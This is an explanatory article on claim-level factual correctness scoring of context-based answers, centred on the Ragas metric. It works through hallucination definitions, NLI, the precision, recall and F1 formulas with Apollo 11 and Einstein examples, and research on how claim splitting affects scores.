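# Claim-level factual correctness scoring of context-based answers and its use in detecting hallucination

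## What is being measured: hallucination, claims and textual inference

Factual correctness scoring is a way of grading language models' answers. An evaluator takes the model's answer and a trusted answer to the same question, splits both into short statements, checks which statements in each answer are supported by the other, and reports the result as a number between 0 and 1. Ragas, a software toolkit for testing question-answering systems, includes a widely used version called *Factual Correctness*, which has a public definition. Developers can also use such a score to look for hallucination, the fluent but unfounded statements that language models are known for, though how well this works depends on how hallucination is defined.

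Suppose someone asks when Apollo 11 landed on the Moon, and a model has to answer from this passage: "Apollo 11 landed on the Moon on 20 July 1969. Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin spent less than a day on the surface." An expert has written a good answer, "Apollo 11 landed on the Moon on 20 July 1969." The model answers, "Apollo 11 landed on the Moon on 20 July 1969. Michael Collins stayed in orbit."

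The passage is called the context. In this example it came with the question, but in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) a search step finds it first. A context-based question is one that the model should answer from such passages. The expert's answer is the reference, and the model's answer is the response. A claim is a short statement that a reader can judge as supported or unsupported on its own. This response contains two claims. The first is the date, which appears in both the context and the reference. The second is about Collins, who did stay in orbit but isn't mentioned in either.

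The table sets those two claims beside two others that a model might have added.

| Claim | Does the context support it? | Does the reference support it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo 11 landed on the Moon on 20 July 1969 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Michael Collins stayed in orbit | No | No | Yes |
| Armstrong and Aldrin spent less than a day on the surface | Yes | No | Yes |
| Michael Collins walked on the Moon | No | No | No |

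In a context-based answer, a hallucination is a claim that the context does not support, whereas a factual error is a claim that is false. The claim that Collins stayed in orbit is therefore a hallucination but not a factual error, while the claim that he walked on the Moon is both. If the passage misprinted the year of the landing as 1968 and the model repeated it, the response would contain a factual error and disagree with the reference, but it would not contain a hallucination.

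The claim about the length of the stay shows a problem with using the score to detect hallucination. The claim is true and comes straight from the context, but it lowers the share of the response's claims that the reference supports, only because the expert had no reason to include it.

### Competing meanings of hallucination

Researchers use the word "hallucination" in different ways. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace it to work on machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source text. Summarization researchers then used it for content that the source document does not support. As models grew more capable, people began to apply it to almost any fluent statement that is factually wrong. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that receives a passage saying that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes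 lives, the model answers that he is a fictional character with no real address. A summarization researcher might call this answer a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while a researcher who studies questions about the world at large might not, because the answer is true.

The summarization sense of hallucination fits context-based questions best, though the early evidence on it is now dated. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) counted a summary as hallucinated if any part of it lacked support in the input document. They called unsupported but correct content factual hallucination. Three annotators judged each one-sentence summary of 500 BBC articles, and more than 70% of the machine-written summaries contained a hallucination. So did 77% of the summaries by BBC journalists, who had added true background that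 was missing from the article text.

Over 90% of the systems' additions that brought in outside material were wrong. But these systems predate modern chatbots, and the one system in the annotation study that was pretrained on a large body of general text produced the most true additions. Factually correct hallucinations are probably more common now. Maynez and colleagues were willing to tolerate them where they improved the summary. That view would suit a sports report better than a chatbot that must answer only from a company's policy documents.

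Recent work mostly distinguishes hallucination from factual error. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) define hallucination as inconsistency with the input or the training data, and hold that judging factuality requires an authority outside the model. In one of their examples, a document places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars, the user asks where they took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris. The answer is true, but it is a hallucination because it contradicts the document. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) makes the same distinction. The *HalluLens* definition is broader than the one for context-based answers because it also covers statements that a model makes without context and that are inconsistent with its training data.

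A harder disagreement concerns claims on which the context has no information. Under the definition that Liu and colleagues propose, a model hallucinates only if a claim is false according to the facts the evaluator has chosen. A claim that those facts leave open is unknown. If the Apollo passage is the only source of those facts, the claim that Collins stayed in orbit is unknown, whereas Maynez and colleagues would count it as a hallucination. Their stricter rule makes sense where users expect answers only from the passages, but a high hallucination count can then include many claims that are true and harmless.

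### Natural language inference

Whichever text a claim is checked against, a person or a program has to decide whether the text supports it. Researchers treat this as a problem of natural language inference (NLI), also known as textual entailment. The task in NLI is to judge whether one text, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The usual labels are entailment, contradiction and neutral.

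Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, collected 570,000 labelled sentence pairs by showing crowd workers a photo caption and asking for one sentence it entails, one it contradicts and one it is neutral towards. In their instructions, the caption "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors" and contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch." It is neutral towards "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", because the dogs could be puppies chasing a stick but need not be.

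Entailment has a direction, so it matters which text is the premise. "Two dogs are in a field" entails "there are animals outdoors", but the reverse does not hold, because the animals could be cows. When an evaluator checks the response's claims, the reference is the premise and each claim is a hypothesis. To find what the response left out, the evaluator swaps the roles and tests the reference's claims against the response.

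NLI also has a looser standard for entailment than logic does. In formal semantics, a premise entails a hypothesis only if the hypothesis is true in every circumstance in which the premise is true. *The Third PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* (Giampiccolo, Magnini and colleagues, 2007), which describes a contest for entailment systems, defines entailment by whether a person would infer from the premise that the hypothesis is most likely true. Annotators could assume common knowledge, such as that a country's capital is in that country.

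They did have to answer no if a reader could not infer every part of the hypothesis. For example, one text reported that a digital rights group had asked the Italian government to investigate Sony, but this did not entail that the government was doing so.

Even with written guidelines, people differ over such cases. In the 2007 contest, pairs of annotators agreed on about 88% of the test items, and the organisers discarded 19% of the text-hypothesis pairs because of disagreement, generally where the hypothesis was more specific than the text. When Bowman and colleagues had a tenth of their text-hypothesis pairs checked, all five annotators chose the same label for only 58% of them, although at least three agreed on 98%. Agreement was lowest for the neutral label. This is a problem for hallucination detection because an unsupported addition, such as the remark about Collins, is a neutral case.

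### Counting claims, counting words and giving one grade

The decision on a single claim is called its verdict, and the scores are computed by counting verdicts. Precision is the share of the response's claims that the reference supports, and recall is the share of the reference's claims that the response supports. In the Apollo example, precision is one half because the reference supports the date but doesn't mention Collins. Recall is 1 because the reference's only claim appears in the response. F1 is an average of the two that falls closer to the lower one, so a response needs both to be high to get a high F1.

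Splitting texts and checking claims takes a lot of work, and there are easier ways to compare two answers. The oldest is to count the words they share. ROUGE, long a standard score for summaries, counts shared words and sequences of words. A wrong answer can still score well this way. Changing 1969 to 1968 in the Apollo answer leaves nine of its ten words matching the reference.

Wordy answers cause the opposite problem. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023) gives the example of a user asking where One Direction are from. The reference is "London, England". The sentence "One Direction are from London, England" scores zero on exact match, which requires identical text, and 0.5 on an F1 computed over words. The model went on to mention Mullingar, which is correct but has no support in the supplied passages. Comparing the answer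 with the reference alone cannot reveal that missing support. The paper's human judges accepted 961 of 1,200 responses as correct, and exact match gave full marks to 22% of those.

Word counting had some success there. The proportion of the reference's words found in the response averaged 0.85 for answers that people judged correct and 0.23 for the others. But reference answers in two of the three datasets averaged two or three words, so the measure may not work for paragraph-length answers.

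Later evidence is less favorable to word overlap. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares ROUGE with an LLM judge, meaning a language model prompted to grade an answer, on 200 answers that three people had also labelled. Agreement with the human labels was 0.142 for ROUGE and 0.723 for the judge. The researchers chose the sample to include cases where ROUGE and the judge conflicted. The gap may well be narrower on ordinary answers, but ROUGE was a poor guide when the two methods disagreed.

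The same result supports asking a judge for one overall verdict, at least when answers are short. Long answers are harder to grade that way. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found that ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. A single yes or no misdescribes such a sentence, and a mark out of ten does not show the developer which part to fix.

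*Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) compared three automatic methods of judging faithfulness with human judgment. For questions about 50 Wikipedia pages, human annotators picked the more faithful of two answers. Checking the answers statement by statement led to the same choice 95% of the time. Having ChatGPT score each answer from 0 to 10 matched the annotators 72% of the time, and asking ChatGPT to choose between the answers matched them 54% of the time, little better than chance.

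This was a small test and probably an easy one, because ChatGPT had written one answer in each pair without seeing the page. The researchers also broke ties at random, which puts a coarse ten-point scale at a disadvantage. *Can We Trust the Judges?* supports the same conclusion with a test on deliberately corrupted answers, in which Ragas' factual correctness metric tracked the corruption better than LLM judges did.

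### From summaries to reference answers

The method originated in research on summarization. In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) introduced FactCC, a model that checks each sentence of a summary, which they called a claim, against the whole source document. Models trained on existing inference and fact-checking datasets had a class-balanced accuracy of about 52% on this task, where guessing would give 50%, while FactCC reached 74%. FactCC was trained on sentences from news articles that a program had either paraphrased or falsified by swapping names and numbers or adding a negation.

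Maynez and colleagues reported in 2020 that entailment scores followed human judgements of faithfulness more closely than word overlap did. The correlation was still only moderate, at 0.431, compared with 0.197 for the best version of ROUGE. They also noted that a system can always pass an entailment check by copying the first sentence of a document, since the document entails that sentence. They therefore wanted entailment checks used alongside a comparison with a reference, which would expose a summary that leaves out important content.

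FActScore, by Min and colleagues, splits text into smaller units called atomic facts, which are short sentences with one piece of information each. Min and colleagues relate this idea to the "summarization content units" that Nenkova and Passonneau proposed in 2004. The score is the percentage of atomic facts supported by a chosen knowledge source that users trust. It deliberately does not measure whether the facts are true in some global sense.

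When their biographies of 183 people were checked claim by claim against Wikipedia, ChatGPT scored 58% and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored 71%. The score depends partly on how the text is split into claims. It measures only precision, the share of a model's claims that are supported, so a model can raise it by writing less.

Later in 2023, Es and colleagues applied the same procedure to RAG systems, checking claims against the context instead of Wikipedia. Their faithfulness score is the share of the response's claims that the context supports, and it requires no reference answer. Their toolkit, Ragas, also has a factual correctness metric that compares the response with a reference answer. Ragas splits both texts into claims, which makes it possible to calculate recall.

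The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, now lists that metric in its public *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. The entry describes the same three steps of claim decomposition, NLI and calculation, and recommends the metric for fields where unsupported statements could do serious harm. The OECD neither vets nor endorses the tools it lists, so the entry is not evidence that the metric works.

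## Calculating the score step by step

The Factual Correctness metric takes two texts, the response and the reference, and returns one number. Ragas lists no other required input, so the metric doesn't use the user's question or the context.

### From two answers to three counts

The calculation has five steps.

1. A language model splits the response into claims.
2. The model checks each of these claims against the reference.
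3. The model splits the reference into claims.
4. The model checks each of these claims against the response.
5. A program counts the verdicts and combines the counts into a score.

A language model performs every step before the final count. It uses one prompt to list claims in both splitting steps and another to judge whether a text supports each listed claim in both checking steps. Any mistake in splitting or checking directly affects the score.

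The check on the response's claims and the check on the reference's claims are independent. vignesh14052002 (2025), who proposed a change to the Ragas code, pointed out that running both at once would halve the evaluation time. According to an automated review of the proposal, precision requires only the response's claims, so the program can skip steps 3 and 4 when a user wants only that score.

Under the checking prompt, which Ragas uses for both faithfulness and factual correctness, a claim gets a verdict of 1 if the text supports it and 0 if it does not. In one sample from Ragas' *Modifying prompts in metrics*, the passage describes machine learning as a field within artificial intelligence that enables systems to learn from data. The claim that machine learning uses statistical techniques is true, but it gets a 0 because the passage doesn't mention them. A claim that contradicted the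 passage would also get a 0, since there is no separate verdict for claims the text neither supports nor contradicts.

Users can rewrite either prompt. The guide's example of a stricter checking prompt tells the model to accept only what the text states directly. The guide also says a well-tuned prompt improves accuracy by 10–20%, but gives no data for the figure. Two teams can apply the same metric to the same answers and get different results because they use different prompts, language models, or settings for how finely the model splits a text.

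Ragas defines the three counts as follows.

- True positives (TP) are claims in the response that are present in the reference.
- False positives (FP) are claims in the response that are not present in the reference.
- False negatives (FN) are claims in the reference that are not present in the response.

The names come from the testing of classifiers, and "false positive" is easy to misread because a claim counted as one can be true. The earlier remark that Michael Collins stayed in orbit, for example, would count as a false positive. There is no count of true negatives because those would be all the claims that appear in neither answer, and the number of such claims is unlimited.

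### Precision, recall and F1

Three formulas turn the counts into scores:

Precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × Precision × Recall / (Precision + Recall)

A setting called the mode determines which of the three Ragas returns. The default is F1.

In the documentation's example, the response is "The Eiffel Tower is located in Paris." The reference contains the same sentence and adds that the tower is 1000ft tall. The response has one claim and the reference supports it, so TP is 1 and FP is 0. The response leaves out the height, so FN is 1. Precision is 1/1 = 1, recall is 1/2 = 0.5, and F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5 ≈ 0.67. Ragas prints 0.67 in the default mode and 1.0 in precision mode.

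F1 can also be calculated directly from the counts. It is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which means that 1/F1 is the ordinary average of 1/Precision and 1/Recall. Those two fractions are (TP + FP)/TP and (TP + FN)/TP. Averaging them and turning the result upside down gives:

F1 = TP / (TP + 0.5 × (FP + FN))

For the Eiffel Tower answer this is 1 / (1 + 0.5), again 0.67. False positives and false negatives affect F1 only through their sum. If the response and reference were swapped, so that the response added the height instead of leaving it out, TP would be 1, FP would be 1 and FN would be 0, and F1 would still be 0.67. Hallucination detection needs to distinguish these cases, since leaving something out is not a hallucination. Precision does distinguish them, at 1 for the omission and 0.5 for the addition.

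Users can also tilt the balance with a number called beta. Ragas sets it to 1 by default. A higher value gives more weight to recall and a lower one favors precision. The general formula, of which F1 is the case where beta is 1, is:

F-beta = (1 + beta²) × Precision × Recall / (beta² × Precision + Recall)

The Eiffel Tower answer would score 0.56 with beta at 2 and 0.83 with beta at 0.5. The answer and the verdicts are the same in both cases, so a score reported without its mode and beta is hard to interpret.

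The best mode depends on what the evaluator wants from an answer. Ispas, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Lighter and Robust Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, treat recall as more lenient than F1. In their example, if a user asks in which country Albert Einstein was born and the model also gives the country's population, the extra detail lowers F1 but doesn't affect recall. They recommend F1 when answers should match the structure of the reference, and recall when the reader wants specific information and doesn't mind extra details. They used recall in their own tests of correctness.

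However, recall is a poor choice for detecting hallucination, because a response could include every claim in the reference, add ten invented ones, and still have a recall of 1.

Evaluators who want more than one of these numbers should compute them from a single set of verdicts. If they run the metric once in precision mode and once in F1 mode, the model splits and checks the response twice, and it may not produce the same claims both times.

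### Errors, additions and omissions

Suppose a reference about Apollo 11 contains four claims: the mission landed on the Moon on 20 July 1969, Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin walked on the surface, Michael Collins stayed in orbit, and the crew returned to Earth on 24 July. The table shows how five responses would score if the model split them into claims the same way and checked every claim correctly.

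| Response | TP | FP | FN | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four claims, but with the landing in 1968 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| All four claims and one true extra detail | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| All four claims and three true extra details | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Three claims, without the landing date | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
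| The landing date only | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

The wrong date adds one false positive, because the reference doesn't support a landing in 1968, and one false negative, because the response doesn't contain the correct date. A true extra detail, for example that a Saturn V rocket launched the crew, adds only one false positive. It seems right that F1 falls further for the mistake than for the addition. But the response with three true extras scores slightly lower than the one with the wrong date, so a developer who read only the F1 scores would pick the answer that contains an error.

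The score also can't distinguish a true addition from a false one. If the response said that the rocket took off from Texas, and the reference didn't mention the launch site, this false claim would count as one false positive, just as the Saturn V would. The same problem affects RAGChecker, a set of metrics for testing RAG systems. Ru, Qiu and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *RAGCHECKER* that their metrics don't separate claims that a text contradicts from claims it doesn't mention, and they suggest penalizing the two differently in future versions. That would help with the wrong date, which the reference contradicts, but not with the launch from Texas, which the reference doesn't mention.

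A single mistake can also lower the score by different amounts. In an example from Ragas' *Answer correctness*, which documents an older metric, the reference places Einstein's birth in Germany in 1879 and the response places it in Spain in 1879. The year is a true positive, Spain is a false positive and the missing Germany is a false negative, so F1 is 1 / (1 + 1), or 0.5. Ispas and colleagues use a similar wrong answer, that Einstein was born in Barcelona, Spain, in 1879, and split it into separate claims for the country, city and year. Against the Ragas reference, that answer would have two false positives and an F1 of 0.4, because the wrong birthplace produces two false claims instead of one.

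The last response in the table, which gives only the landing date, also receives an F1 of 0.4. It contains no mistakes, so its precision is 1, but its score is low because it gives only one of the four reference claims. The answer is thin if the user wanted to know everything that happened on the mission, but if the user asked only for the landing date, it is complete and the reference is too long. The metric can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't take the question as input. Limiting references to what the user asked for would avoid much of this problem.

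A refusal such as "I don't know" may contain no claims, in which case TP and FP are both 0. Precision is then undefined, because it is 0 divided by 0. F1 calculated from the counts is 0, the same as for an answer whose claims are all wrong. If a system is supposed to decline when the passages don't contain the answer, this 0 could be a sign of good behavior.

### Recall adds up two kinds of claims

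A less obvious problem with the recall formula is that it adds TP, a number of response claims, to FN, a number of reference claims. This does no harm when each supported response claim matches one reference claim, but it can distort the result when the model splits one answer into finer claims than the other.

For example, suppose a reference makes two claims, that Apollo 11 landed on the Moon on 20 July 1969 and that Michael Collins stayed in orbit. A response splits the first claim into four short sentences: "Apollo 11 landed on the Moon. The landing was in 1969. The month was July. The day was the 20th." These count as four claims, all supported by the reference, so TP is 4. The response omits the claim about Collins, so FN is 1. The documented formula gives a recall of 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.8, although the response covers only half of the reference's claims.

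Ru and colleagues avoid this by calculating recall from reference claims only, dividing the number that the response supports by the total. For the short sentences about the landing, this recall is 0.5. Precision is 1 under both definitions. RAGChecker also uses the harmonic mean of precision and recall as its overall score, which here is 0.67. The Ragas formula gives 0.89 for the same answer and verdicts. RAGChecker counts supported claims separately in each direction, so it has no single TP, and F1 has to be calculated from precision and recall instead of with the shortcut that uses three counts.

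The distortion can also make recall too low. Suppose the reference consists of the four short sentences about the landing and a fifth about Collins, and the response is the single claim that Apollo 11 landed on the Moon on 20 July 1969. TP is 1 because the response has only one claim, and FN is 1 because only the sentence about Collins is missing. The Ragas formula gives a recall of 0.5, while RAGChecker's gives 4/5, or 0.8.

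The two formulas give the same result when the number of supported response claims equals the number of reference claims that the response supports. Both also equal 1 when the response has at least one supported claim and omits no reference claims. The gap between them is therefore probably small when both answers have a similar style and length. It could be much larger when the response is wordy and the reference is terse, or when the response repeats one correct point in several wordings and the model lists each as a separate claim.

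This way of counting doesn't seem to be a slip in one version of the documentation. The Ragas documentation for version 0.2.0 gives the same definitions, and the review of vignesh14052002's proposed change describes checking the claims from each answer against the other answer, without pairing them. Ispas and colleagues define their counts in the same mixed way, which matters more for them because recall is their main score for correctness.

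RAGChecker's recall is easier to interpret, but it still depends on how the model splits the reference. In the example with five short sentences, the date accounts for four fifths of the reference only because someone wrote it as four sentences. An evaluator can keep the split the same across responses by splitting each reference once, correcting the list of claims by hand, and reusing it. Ragas' verdicts would be enough to calculate this recall, because step 4 already checks every reference claim against the response.

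### The older answer correctness score

Ragas also has a metric called answer correctness, which is easy to confuse with factual correctness. When Albuquerque (2024) proposed adding the beta setting to answer correctness, a reviewer replied that Ragas had a factual correctness score from version 0.2 onwards. Papers and evaluation reports use both metrics, but their scores aren't interchangeable.

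Answer correctness has a factual part and a similarity part. Unlike the factual correctness metric, it also takes the user's question as an input. For the factual part, a language model splits the response and the reference into statements and sorts them into true positives, false positives and false negatives, and the program calculates F1 with the shortcut formula. The similarity part measures how close the embedding of the response is to that of the reference. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. The final score is a weighted average of the two parts, and by default Ragas gives the factual part a weight of 0.75 and the similarity part a weight of 0.25.

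Similarity is an imprecise measure of whether an answer is right. In an example from Ragas, the response and the reference both date the first Super Bowl to 15 January 1967 and differ only in that the response abbreviates the month to "Jan". Because of this difference, the answer correctness score is 0.95 rather than 1. If the factual part is 1, as it should be, and the default weights apply, the similarity is only about 0.8.

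High similarity can also offset part of the penalty for an error. The response that says Einstein was born in Spain shares most of its words with the reference, and its factual score is 0.5. If its similarity were 0.9, answer correctness would be 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.6, which is higher than the factual score alone.

*A Comparative Study of Language Models for Khmer Retrieval-Augmented Question Answering* (Ros, Pov and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 200 questions about telecom documents in Khmer, the main language of Cambodia. GPT-4o-mini judged the claims. The paper includes all the steps for one question, translated into English, which show how the parts of the score combine.

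The user asked which code cancels unwanted add-on services on a mobile phone, and the reference was one instruction to dial a certain code. The response gave the same code and added that the user could cancel without a balance check, identity check, top-up or call to customer service.

The judge listed three claims for the factual score. One was only that the code cancels the services, and it counted as a true positive. The other two repeated the code with the extra details, and both counted as false positives. The answer left out nothing in the reference, so recall was 1. Precision was 1/3, and factual correctness was 0.5.

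However, when the judge compared the same response with the retrieved passages, it split the response into four statements and found that the passages supported all four, giving a faithfulness score of 1. The response lost half of its factual correctness score for details that came from the context. Both false positives contained the correct code. If the judge had not also listed the code as a separate claim, TP and the score would both have been 0.

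The similarity between the response and the reference was 0.80. Ros and colleagues weighted the two parts equally, so answer correctness was 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.80, or 0.65. With Ragas' default weights, it would have been 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.80, or 0.575. A response with the same similarity but the wrong code and no correct facts would still have scored 0.40 with equal weights and 0.20 with the default weights.

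The weights can change which model scores higher. Llama-SEA-LION-v2, a model built for Southeast Asian languages, averaged 0.217 for factual correctness and 0.766 for similarity. The general-purpose model Qwen3.5 averaged 0.303 and 0.661. With equal weights, Llama-SEA-LION-v2 scored slightly higher on answer correctness, at 0.488 against 0.480. The default weights would put Qwen3.5 ahead, at about 0.39 against 0.35. The researchers didn't have people grade the answers, so there is no independent evidence of which order is right. Since the ranking depends on the weights, it makes sense to report factual correctness separately.

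Factual correctness was low for all five models, with a best average of 0.380. Ros and colleagues attribute this to the specific content of the documents, such as phone numbers, web addresses and the numbers of legal articles, where a partly correct answer gets a low F1. The search step is another likely cause, because it placed the right passage among the top three for only 28.5% of the questions. The published example suggests a third cause, which is that correct details missing from the reference count as false positives. Neither that example nor the average shows how common this was. Finding out would require reading the false positives and sorting them into mistakes and harmless additions.

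## Splitting answers and references into claims

The counts used to calculate a factual correctness score come from lists of claims that a language model has written. If the model splits an answer badly, the score can be wrong even when every claim is judged correctly.

### What makes a claim usable

A claim must meet four requirements before anyone can check it properly. It must be faithful to its source, meaning it is true if the sentence it came from is true. It must make sense without the rest of the answer. Evidence must be able to confirm or refute it. And it must be small enough for one verdict to apply to all of it.

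Suppose a response about Michael Collins includes the sentence "He stayed in orbit, which was a lonely job." If a splitter extracts the claim "He stayed in orbit," a reader can't tell who "he" is. "The job was lonely" is an opinion, which a reference is unlikely to settle. "Collins stayed in orbit for a week" adds a detail that isn't in the response. A splitter can also remove an error, which is harder to notice. Huang (2025) warns in *DecMetrics* that a splitter can turn a false statement about someone's birth into a true one, so the response gets credit for a fact it got wrong.

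The size requirement gives no natural point at which to stop splitting. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) give the example of a sentence saying that California and New York banned plastic bags. It can easily be split into one claim per state, but a splitter could go on to produce "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists". Metropolitansky and Larson leave size out of their own criteria for this reason, and because earlier studies didn't find that smaller claims consistently make fact-checking more accurate.

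Decontextualization means rewriting a claim so that it stands alone. How much context a claim needs is hard to judge by eye. In another example from Metropolitansky and Larson, John Smith appears on a podcast about electric vehicles and argues for government regulation, and the splitter writes "John Smith supports government regulations." The claim reads well, but a fact-checker might find that Smith opposes regulation in healthcare and judge it false. Metropolitansky and Larson therefore propose that missing context matters only if adding it would change the verdict.

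A reference answer covers much less than the web, so missing context in claims probably causes fewer wrong verdicts in factual correctness scoring than it would in checking against the web. It can still cause some, for example when the reference mentions two men and the claim says only "he". The Ragas metric also doesn't use the question, which can leave out context the splitter needs. If someone asks when Apollo 11 landed and the response is "On 20 July 1969", the splitter can't determine from the response what happened on that date.

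### Atomicity and coverage

Ragas has two settings for splitting, atomicity and coverage, and users can set each to low or high. Atomicity controls how finely the model divides a sentence, and coverage controls how much of the sentence's content the claims keep.

The documentation illustrates atomicity with a sentence that makes three points about Albert Einstein: he was a German theoretical physicist, he developed the theory of relativity, and he contributed to quantum mechanics. High atomicity splits this sentence into three claims, while low atomicity keeps it as one.

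Another example describes Charles Babbage as an English mathematician, philosopher, inventor and mechanical engineer. With both settings high, the model produces four claims, one per occupation. With both low, it produces only the claims that Babbage was an English mathematician and that he was an inventor. The settings control the split only approximately, since the "high" Einstein split still combines his nationality with his profession and the "low" Babbage split still divides the sentence.

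The low setting also drops two of Babbage's occupations. Dropping them does little harm if they are true, but a splitter can drop an invented detail just as easily. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) uses a made-up sentence that calls Babbage a French mathematician, philosopher and food critic. If the splitter keeps only the claim that he was a mathematician, a reference that mentions this will support it and precision will be 1, because the wrong nationality and the invented career are never checked. Ragas suggests low atomicity and low coverage when only the key information matters, but detecting hallucinations requires high coverage.

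The table shows how much the split can affect a score. The reference is the Einstein sentence, and the response is the same sentence with its ending changed, so that he "developed the theory of relativity and discovered the electron" (J. J. Thomson discovered the electron). The table applies the same kind of split to both sentences and assumes that every verdict is correct.

| How the model splits both sentences | Response claims supported | Reference claims missing | Precision | F1 |
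|---|---|---|---|---|
| One claim each | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Three claims each, as in the documentation | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Four claims each, with nationality separate | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Three claims each, then the last one dropped | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The response contains the same one error in every row, but its score ranges from 0 to 1. When the whole response is treated as one claim, the error about the electron means it gets no credit for the correct part. Splitting the correct part into more claims makes the error count for less.

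Real answers show a similar effect. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, had five models write biographies and graded the biographies against Wikipedia, once by claim and once by sentence. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, 72% of the claims were correct but only 46% of the sentences were. The gap was between 26 and 30 percentage points for all five models. Part of it may exist because the researchers left out subjective claims but kept every sentence. But the answers also had about five claims per sentence, so each sentence had several chances to contain a mistake.

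### The same biographies under different splitters

Wanner, Ebner and colleagues tested how much the choice of splitter alone can change a score. They took 6,000 biographies that Min and colleagues released with FActScore, 500 from each of 12 language models. They split every biography in several ways and checked the claims against Wikipedia with the same checker each time.

Five of the splitters were prompts for a language model. One came from FActScore and another from WiCE, a dataset of claims from Wikipedia. The third was an instruction to split each sentence as much as possible, and the fourth also included a grammatical analysis of the sentence. For the fifth, the researchers wrote examples in which each claim gives one property of a thing or one relation between two things, an approach inspired by Bertrand Russell's logical atomism. The sixth splitter, PredPatt, used grammatical rules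 to extract pieces of the sentence, which a language model then turned into fluent English.

| Splitter | Claims per biography | Average score, 12 models | ChatGPT's score | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE prompt | 20.2 | 33.0% | 51.4% | 54.8% |
| Prompt with grammatical analysis | 28.1 | 33.8% | 50.7% | 53.3% |
| FActScore prompt | 32.6 | 35.3% | 52.2% | 55.9% |
| "As much as possible" prompt | 32.9 | 34.9% | 52.1% | 56.1% |
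| PredPatt rules | 33.2 | 24.1% | 36.8% | 35.6% |
| Russell-inspired prompt | 43.5 | 33.0% | 48.2% | 51.1% |

The range from 24.1% to 35.3% is mostly due to PredPatt. The average scores of the five prompts are within 2.3 points of each other, and the two prompts that differ most in the number of claims have the same average score. So a finer split doesn't reliably raise or lower the score across many answers, though it can greatly change the score of a single sentence.

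PredPatt scored low partly because the original sentences supported only 86% of its claims, compared with 94% to 98% for the prompts. For example, it turned a sentence about the mathematician John Nash's degrees into "The bachelor possessed a master's degree." It was also the only splitter with which ChatGPT scored above GPT-4, so a poor splitter can change which system appears more accurate.

Wanner and colleagues recommend checking each claim against the sentence it came from and discarding any that the sentence doesn't support. This raised the average from 35.3% to 38.0% with the FActScore prompt and from 24.1% to 27.6% with PredPatt. The filter can't restore content that the splitter left out.

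The worked examples in a prompt seemed to matter more than its instructions. The FActScore prompt and the "as much as possible" prompt used the same examples but different instructions, and they split the Nash sentence identically. Both produced claims that repeated earlier ones with a little more detail. One wrong fact can then appear in several claims and count as several errors. The comparison covered only English biographies written by models from 2023, so the size of these effects may differ for short answers about a company's documents.

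### When splitting helps and when it adds noise

A change in the score doesn't show whether splitting makes the verdicts more accurate. Hu, Long and Wang (2024) tested this in *Decomposition Dilemmas* by giving checkers the same texts whole and split into claims. For the split texts, they combined the claim results into one verdict and compared it with the human label.

The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of a checker's accuracy on supported and on unsupported texts. Guessing would give 50%. The short texts are single claims from Wikipedia, and the longer ones are ChatGPT's answers to questions about world knowledge. VeriScore is a splitter designed to keep only verifiable claims. AlignScore and MiniCheck are models built to check claims.

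| Texts | Checker | Whole text | VeriScore split | WiCE split | FActScore split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.3% | 56.9% |
| Short | MiniCheck | 80.0% | 74.7% | 76.8% | 71.1% |
| Longer | MiniCheck | 56.8% | 59.0% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| Longer | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 64.4% | 57.9% |

On short texts, two of the three splitters helped the weak checker slightly, but all three hurt the strong one. On longer texts, the results were mixed. The FActScore prompt, which produced the most claims, did worse than no splitting in three of the four rows.

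Hu and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. A checker is more accurate on a simple claim than on a complicated text, but every extra claim is another opportunity for something to go wrong. In their notation, splitting helps when

A(k_d) × (1 − E) > A(k_o) × (1 − e_r)

Here A(k) is the checker's accuracy on a text of complexity k, k_o is the complexity of the original text, and k_d is the average complexity of the claims. E is the combined error from splitting the text and searching for evidence on every claim, and e_r is the error from a single search.

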